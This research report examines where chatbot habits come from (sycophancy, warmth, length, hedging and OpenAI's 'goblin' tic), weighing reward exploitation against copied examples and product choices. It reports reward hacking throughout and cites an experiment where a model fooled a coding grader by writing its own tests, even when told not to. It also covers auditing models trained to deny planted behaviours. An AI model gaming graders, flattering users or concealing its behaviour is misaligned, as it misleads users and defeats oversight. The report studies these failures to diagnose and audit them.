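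Their experiment still involved some reward training, since the five models were finished assistants, ChatGPT had written the original replies, and GPT-4o had rewritten them. Earlier reward training may have left the five models inclined to agree, and the warm tone may only have brought this out. Running the same experiment on base models would help separate the two effects. The rewriting could also have softened some corrections, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

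### The dispute about warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that fine-tuning on old ChatGPT conversations can damage a model whatever their tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, the shares of correct answers were:

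| Test | Before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, the training itself caused the damage, and warmth did not add to it. This is a better control than the cold replies, because rewriting replies to be direct and concise may itself improve a model. But Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which could have caused enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of tone.

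Their results also provide little evidence about agreement, because the original Llama model resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time on their sycophancy test, which left it almost no room to become more agreeable. The other two models resisted about 6% and 4% of the time.

Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does make models less honest. They built a smaller training set that matched the kinds of task in their tests, and had GPT-4o write two versions of the answers, one warm throughout and one in a tone suited to each subject. They then measured whether the trained models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Uniform warmth lowered the honesty score in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, and the varied-tone models scored higher than the warm ones each time. The varied version also taught a firm tone on prompts that invite flattery, so its answers probably differed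 in substance as well as in warmth.

Developers can make a model warmer on some topics than on others. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth throughout cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried.

When a company's rules and prompts ask for warmth, the company very probably wanted a warm chatbot. It's less certain that the warmth makes the chatbot agree with users more. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make this likely, at least in models trained to be warm about everything, but the dispute over controls leaves the size of the effect open. A developer could settle the matter for its own model by fine-tuning one copy on a set of replies and another on the same replies rewritten to be warmer, then asking both copies questions with and without a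 mistaken belief in them. Outsiders can compare a warm and a neutral system prompt on one model, but this is a weaker test because Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning.

### Length

An answer may be long because the question needs it, because the user chose detailed replies, or because the developer likes thoroughness. In those cases, the extra text should appear mostly where there is more to explain. If the model learned its length by copying example answers, its replies should be about as long as those examples. If it is exploiting a reward, its replies should be longer even when there is nothing to add.

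The best-known evidence for the last explanation comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters against reward models built from three sets of preferences. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted replies into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how far the reward rose within each band. For the answers that people had rated, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among replies of similar length.

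| Source of the preferences | Average length before | Average length after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating answers to general questions | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| Automatically generated chat replies | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a reply was to a target length. Models trained this way won 56% of comparisons with the supervised model on the general questions, 59% on the technical ones and 64% on chat. Models trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may rate long answers higher.

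However, length doesn't fully explain these wins. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight replies from the supervised model won only 48% of the time, although those replies were longer (141 tokens) than those from length-only training (118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model learned to be more descriptive. A crude reward for length may therefore have produced some useful detail.

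Newer tests change the length of an answer while keeping the question the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers to be wordier, then rewrite them again so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. Preference models, meaning reward models and language models used as judges, chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, which is about the smallest difference from an even split that can be detected with 100 pairs. The rewriting may also have changed the content. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommended daily duration and a mention of cortisol, so a judge could prefer the longer version for its added information.

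*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of answer pair to test whether judges prefer longer answers for their length or their quality. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In the others, the shorter answer is a truncated copy of a complete one. A judge that favours length itself should choose the longer answer in both kinds, while a judge of quality should choose it only when the shorter one is incomplete. Three judges favoured the elaborated answers, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, at −0.12, but still chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time.

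Reward models can now be biased against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics questions, where a longer answer need not be more correct. They compared an incorrect solution of about 180 words with two correct ones, a concise one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones picked it less often and sometimes preferred the short incorrect answer. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

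A tester therefore can't assume that a chatbot released in 2026 is long-winded because its reward model scores long answers higher. Training with the reward model might have shortened its replies, in which case their length would come from example answers, user ratings or a deliberate preference for detail.

There is also evidence that length is sometimes useful. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, each extra 100 characters was associated with a 0.32-point lower error rate. When OpenAI shortened GPT-6 Luna's answers, factual errors rose. Neither finding proves that length prevents errors, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. It argues that when developers correct one bias, training can shift to another feature that raters tend to like. A company that penalises length might, for instance, get shorter answers that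 sound more certain.

### Does the extra length buy anything?

A direct test of length would hold the content fixed and measure how the extra words affect readers. It needs a few hundred replies to questions that end in a decision with a known right answer, such as whether a baker's plan loses money. An editor lists every claim in each reply and writes the shortest version that keeps them all. Someone else checks that version against the list, because accidentally dropping claims would turn this into a test of completeness. Each reader gets the original or the short version at random, makes the decision and rates the reply.

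| Result for the long version, compared with the short one | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| More right decisions, higher ratings | The extra words help people understand, so a deliberate choice is plausible |
| No more right decisions, higher ratings | People like length itself, and a reward built from ratings would favour it |
| No more right decisions, no higher ratings | The length serves neither goal, which suggests copied examples or a reward model that misjudges people |
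| Fewer right decisions, higher ratings | The padding hides something that matters, and ratings reward it |

In the bread reply, both versions would mention delivery costs, but someone reading the 600-word version might miss them. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the share of readers who decide correctly, the tester needs about 1,500 readers per version if that share is roughly 60%.

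A second comparison would test whether the content itself helps readers. The editor writes a third version with half the claims removed, and if readers make worse decisions with it, the complete answer was more useful. A tester should also repeat the comparison with users who have asked for detail, because they may want the longer version even when it doesn't change their decisions.

These results would show what length is good for, which is evidence of what a sensible developer would want. To learn whether a reward produced the length, the developer would have to score the long and short versions with its own reward signals. If the signals score the long version higher but readers don't prefer it, the signals are faulty. Outsiders could use public reward models instead, but these differ so much in how they score length that the result would be weak evidence about a particular company's.

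Reward exploitation is a well-supported cause of long answers in systems like those of 2023, but its role in current systems is uncertain. The evidence above doesn't favour it over copying or product choice as the explanation for any particular chatbot's long answers, and deciding between them would require testing that chatbot's signals.

### Three kinds of hedging

Hedging covers at least three habits: stating uncertainty ("I'm not sure what couriers charge"), adding legal or medical caution (such as advice to see a professional), and adding empty qualifications ("costs can vary") that don't help the reader judge how likely the answer is to be right. The bread reply contained the last two but stated no doubt about any particular fact.

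Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training might suppress stated uncertainty. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, and the tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

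The training formula from earlier shows how large the effect could be. Assume that a model guesses half the time on questions where it is 30% sure, and that it can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Guessing then earns 0.3 more than abstaining, and at β = 2 the guessing rate rises from 50% to 65%. If each wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the rate would instead fall from 50% to 31%.

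Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the confidence threshold, t, above which it should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, and not answering earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

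Their argument is mainly about how developers evaluate models, but reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards applies the same incentive directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training could cut a model's refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, appropriate refusals largely returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

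Reward models trained on preferences also penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues put expressions of uncertainty in front of answers and found that all five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for ones with words of certainty and −1.86 for ones with words of doubt. In the human preference data it examined, people marked down expressions of doubt but didn't favour expressions of certainty.

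Models can also become more confident before any reward is used in training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two open model families through post-training and found that they concentrated more of their probability on a single answer at each stage, starting with supervised fine-tuning. These are internal probabilities, which can sharpen without changing how often a model says "perhaps". Still, the fact that a chatbot never expresses doubt isn't clear evidence of an exploited reward.

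### What heavy hedging points to

If ordinary rewards discourage stated uncertainty, something else probably leads a chatbot to admit doubt often. Its developer may have written a rule or example answers that favour candour, or changed the reward. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, on a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time.

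| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

Grading answers only as right or wrong would rank the older model slightly higher, so the newer model's caution probably didn't come from rewards based on that kind of grading. The best explanation is a deliberate change, since OpenAI says it aims to reduce overconfident errors, but the figures don't show whether it made that change through training examples, rewards or both.

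A reward can also produce too much hedging if it punishes false claims more than vague ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains an image-captioning model by comparing the claims in its captions. Its designers worried that the model might score well by hedging everything, presumably because a judge can't easily mark "possibly a dog" as false. They therefore allow more hedges in longer captions and multiply the reward by e^(−0.1 × hedges over the allowance). One excess hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. This safeguard is for captioning and doesn't measure how often chatbots exploit such rewards, but it shows that whether reward training reduces hedging depends on the reward.

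Reward models may favor empty qualification. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared specific answers to scientific questions with vague ones that made many broad claims. Reward models chose the vague answers far more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less. Stated doubt and vagueness can look alike in a chatbot's reply, yet the same reward model might discourage one and encourage the other.

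*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Companies might have removed disclaimers on purpose, or raters might have disliked them. GPT-4 used them in 16.5% of its answers overall but in 43.7% of those on mental health, and this concentration on a sensitive topic looks more like policy than a general tendency to add caveats. A chatbot that still adds disclaimers routinely is more likely to be following an instruction, as Claude does when its prompt tells it to say it isn't a financial adviser.

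A model could have learned any of the three habits by copying the example answers in its supervised training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that the Tülu 3 models had learned from supervised data, and found that later preference and reward training strengthened some and weakened others but generally didn't remove them. A model may therefore keep hedging because its example answers hedged, even if its reward discourages it.

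To tell informative hedges, empty hedges and topic-based disclaimers apart, a tester can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions with known answers and mark each reply as hedged or plain. The hedges are informative if, say, 55% of the hedged replies and 90% of the plain ones are right, and empty if 80% of both are right. For disclaimers, the tester can compare topics on which the chatbot is equally accurate. If disclaimers appear on medicine and money but not on history, that suggests they follow a rule about topics rather than the model's confidence.

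Among the kinds of hedging, stated uncertainty allows the firmest conclusion. Several reward models and most common tests penalise it, so frequent, accurate admissions of doubt are fairly good evidence of policy or of an unusual reward. Frequent disclaimers probably reflect policy too, although the evidence comes mostly from one medical study. The origin of empty qualification is much less certain, since a reward for vagueness and a habit copied from example answers would both produce it. In the bread reply, the remark about a financial adviser most likely came from an instruction, but "costs can vary" could have come from such a reward or such a habit.

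## What did it take to trace ChatGPT's goblin habit to a reward signal?

Developers rarely publish how they found the cause of a habit. OpenAI did so on 29 April 2026 for the goblins and other creatures in its models' metaphors. This habit is easier to trace than warmth or length because a program can count the word "goblin". OpenAI still needed traffic data, reward scores, measurements taken during training and a search of its example answers, and it left out one important experiment.

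### From a complaint to one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

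The count made it unlikely that a few employees had noticed an ordinary word and started seeing it everywhere. It didn't identify the cause of the rise, because GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many ways. It also didn't show how common the words were. If one reply in 100,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175% rise would take that to 2.75 in 100,000.

Modest training pressure could produce such a rise. When a habit is rare, the training formula multiplies its rate by about e^(β × reward advantage). If that exponent is 1, a rare word becomes 172% more common. In the bread example, the same pressure raised agreement from 40% to 64%.

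OpenAI says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and the company looked at which users were getting them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI took this as evidence that the models were not picking up an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this argument reasonable but incomplete, because a model can learn a word from the internet before a reward makes it common.

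The 78-fold difference has other possible causes too. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, which might lead almost any model to mention goblins more often. To separate these causes, a tester would need to ask the same questions with and without the prompt. But neither cause can explain the third of all mentions that came from responses written without the prompt.

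### Auditing the reward

Because mentions had grown over several releases, OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was making the habit stronger. It used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin."

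If questions about fantasy games happened to earn high rewards, goblins would appear in high-scoring outputs even if the word had no effect on the reward. Comparing outputs for the same task removes that problem and gives an estimate of the gap in average reward between replies with a trait and replies without it. The covariance relation predicts that a trait with a positive gap should become more common in training.

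OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the signal had no bias for or against creatures and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. Among 30 such signals, at least one would look that lopsided by chance about a third of the time. But the traffic data had already pointed to Nerdy before the audit, so its reward is unlikely to have stood out by luck.

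The audit doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the creature words themselves or something that may have come with them, such as more jokes or livelier comparisons. The habit would grow in either case, but the fix might differ. If the signal rewards any conspicuous playfulness, a penalty on creature words could leave the model free to pick up another verbal habit, as andreea warns. A direct test would replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same reply and score it again. OpenAI reports no such test, and it doesn't say whether the signal came from a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or human ratings.

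The same kind of audit could work for the four traits in this report, but a word search would not be enough. For the baker's question, a laboratory could use a grader to sort training outputs into those that praise the plan and those that point out the missing postage, then compare the scores each reward signal gave them. A signal that consistently favoured the praise would be a likely cause of the flattery. The grader's mistakes would add noise, and the laboratory would need rewritten pairs to check whether the signal favoured the praise itself or something else, such as length.

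### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit couldn't by itself explain why goblins appeared in ordinary replies. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, mentions might have tripled in both, from 78 to 234 per 10,000 replies with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it.

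OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but a second cause that favoured creatures under every prompt could also have produced it. The audit makes a second cause less likely, because no other signal stood out as clearly. A training run without the Nerdy reward would be a better test.

Experiments on small open models suggest that how far a habit spreads depends on what the model learned earlier. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted goblin mentions under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. When it described a playful mentor, much as Nerdy did, the goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

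They then repeated the experiment on a model that had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. Averaged over three later training prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI's models had already picked up some creature words in their ordinary replies, training under Nerdy may have spread them more easily. This is a guess, because OpenAI's models are much larger and the experiment taught goblin mentions directly through examples instead of rewarding them.

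Zhao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on coding problems, using a grader that the model could fool by writing its own test function. After training under a programmer prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. So a habit that reward produces under one prompt can persist under one that forbids it.

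They limited the spread by penalising the model during training for changing how it replies without a system prompt. In the coding experiment, the penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, while the model kept its gains in accuracy. They also tried it on one of the models that had learned to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt. With the penalty, goblins appeared in 61% of replies under that prompt and 4.5% elsewhere, compared with 56% and 39% without it. A developer could use this method to confine a preset's playfulness, and any goblin habit that comes with it, to that preset.

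### From reward to example answers

OpenAI also identified a way the habit could pass from one model to the next. When a reward favours playful replies and some of them contain goblins, the model mentions goblins more often. Developers reuse some of the model's replies as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and the next model copies them.

Suppose one model's example answers mention goblins once per 10,000 answers, and reward training triples each model's starting rate. Half of the next model's example answers come from its predecessor, and people write the other half without mentioning goblins. The table shows mentions per 10,000 replies after training, ignoring any goblin mentions learned in pretraining.

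| Model | Reward stays | Developer removes the reward after the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 6.75 | 0.75 |

The habit grows with each model because tripling it outweighs halving it. Without the reward it fades, but the second model still mentions goblins more often than the original examples did. To stop the habit sooner, the developer also has to remove goblins from the reused replies.

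OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a word count alone isn't enough. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the examples came from models, or how much they contributed to the habit. The study of OLMo 3 by Blank and colleagues is a reason for caution about blaming these examples, because removing the training pairs that looked most responsible for that model's agreeableness didn't fix the problem.

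### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit and needed the Codex instruction.

Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when the Nerdy personality was removed, then rose again in GPT-5.5. The fall is weak evidence about the reward, because mentions would have dropped by about 66% without any change to the model if Nerdy's users had moved to ChatGPT's ordinary style. The rise is more informative because GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, so the preset's prompt could not have caused it. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* reports that GPT-5.5 was the first public release built on a new pretrained model, codenamed Spud.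 If so, GPT-5.5 probably didn't inherit the habit directly from GPT-5.4's weights and would have had to learn it again from the contaminated examples or the reward.

OpenAI published no figures on how well its repairs worked, as andreea points out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company does test new models for another habit it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which was using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. A similar test for creature words, run on every release, would show whether filtering the examples and removing the reward had worked.

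### What kind of failure was it?

The playfulness was a deliberate product choice. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and designed a reward to encourage that style. OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors unknowingly, so the goblins fit the definition of reward exploitation. It disliked the habit enough to change its training data, though one could argue that a goblin metaphor is the sort of playfulness OpenAI had asked for.

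By GPT-5.5, the habit probably came from both reward and copying. OpenAI also tolerated it for a time as a side effect. The company knew about the rise in November but was not very concerned, and in April it released GPT-5.5 after employees had noticed the creatures in testing. The Codex instruction shows that OpenAI didn't want the creatures there, but it preferred masking the habit to delaying the model.

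### What outsiders could work out

Outsiders noticed the habit well before OpenAI explained it. By mid-March 2026, Hacker News users were discussing it in a thread titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*. One commenter suggested it was a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company recognise its model's text. Another suggested that the model had picked up engineers' slang for hidden bugs and that training had reinforced it.

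In late April people found the instruction against mentioning creatures in the Codex prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the AI commentator Ethan Mollick inferred that the model would probably mention goblins a lot without that line. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, then plotted creature words across GPT models and said it used no such instruction. This was good public evidence that the habit was in the model.

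The cause was much harder to find. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, collected several guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. He was close, though OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward used to train a personality and doesn't mention raters. Another guess was that heavy training on coding problems had taught the model to associate unknown faults with curses.

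The post's author then tested five GPT models through the API, collecting ten replies per question with and without the Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took these results as evidence against a training artefact, but that conclusion was wrong if OpenAI's account is right.

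The test asked for a one-word answer, which left no room for the habit of using creatures as metaphors, such as calling a bug a gremlin. The samples were also tiny. Ten replies with no goblins are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. If one reply in 1,000 contained a goblin, a tester would need about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The table compares OpenAI's findings with what an outsider could have learned.

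| OpenAI's finding | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|
| Mentions rose between versions | Yes, with enough replies to the same questions from each version |
| Mentions clustered under Nerdy | Partly, by switching the preset on and off, but only OpenAI could see its share of traffic |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature outputs | No, because this takes the reward scores |
| Mentions rose during training without the Nerdy prompt | No, because this takes measurements or checkpoints from the training run |
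| GPT-5.5's example answers contained creature words | No, because this takes the training data |

Outside researchers have used elimination to look for the cause of language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing words or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons between models were consistent with a role for training on human feedback, but they couldn't establish that it was the source or identify a particular reward.

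### The missing training run

OpenAI's evidence makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause, but the company hasn't published a training run that removed this reward and changed nothing else. Its fix removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so even if later models mention goblins less, that won't show how much each change contributed.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neat way to run the missing test. Its experiments trained models on scores from a judge with an unrelated preference, such as one for elephants or tigers, and the models could pick up the preference from the scores. To check that the scores were responsible, the researchers had two judges with different preferences score every output. They then trained on:

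reward = c + α × s

Here c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. At α = 1 the reward is the original judge's score, and at α = 0 it is only the part that both judges share. With α = 0 the preference no longer passed to the model in either of the two settings tested, although the model still learned the format of the task. The removed part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so even a slight bias in a reward can teach a habit.

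OpenAI could adapt this by scoring each reply twice, once as written and once with its creatures replaced by ordinary words. Suppose the signal gives the goblin version 6.0 and the plain version 5.6. Then c is 5.8 and s is 0.2, and at α = 0 both versions earn 5.8. The model would still earn more for a playful reply than for a dull one, but it would get no extra reward for mentioning a goblin. If creature words still became more common, the increase would need another explanation. A small model would be enough for a first attempt, although its result might not carry over to GPT-5.5.

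The account is also OpenAI's report on itself, and it gives no absolute rates, margins of error or breakdown by type of task. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly supports the company's analysis of a different training error, in which OpenAI had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning. OpenAI published no comparable outside review of the goblin investigation. Still, its account fits what outsiders had seen.

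A more important gap for this report is that OpenAI's account doesn't return to the complaint that began the investigation, which was that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. That leaves open andreea's question of whether compliments or the tone of a wise mentor increased along with the goblins. The Nerdy reward could plausibly have encouraged both, but they are harder to count than mentions of goblins.

### Audits with a known answer

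OpenAI already knew which habit it was investigating, but auditors often have to find the habit first. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this by training a behaviour into a model and asking an auditor to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B and covering 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

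The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
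| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

More access to the model didn't always help. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had lighter training against confessing, tools that examined the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But across all models, the three best tools required control only over the text the model received or continued. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%.

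The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone, and summaries of test conversations raised this to 41. The same summaries directly described the growing pep, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Someone auditing a real chatbot could also mistake warmth for sycophancy.

In another test, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The models and scoring differ from AuditBench's, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

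These success rates are only for finding a behaviour, whereas OpenAI also traced one to a reward signal. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours through supervised training, and none of their agents could inspect the training data or any reward scores. A test closer to the goblin case would train a model on a reward with a known flaw and ask the auditor to find the flaw, first through chat and then with the training records.
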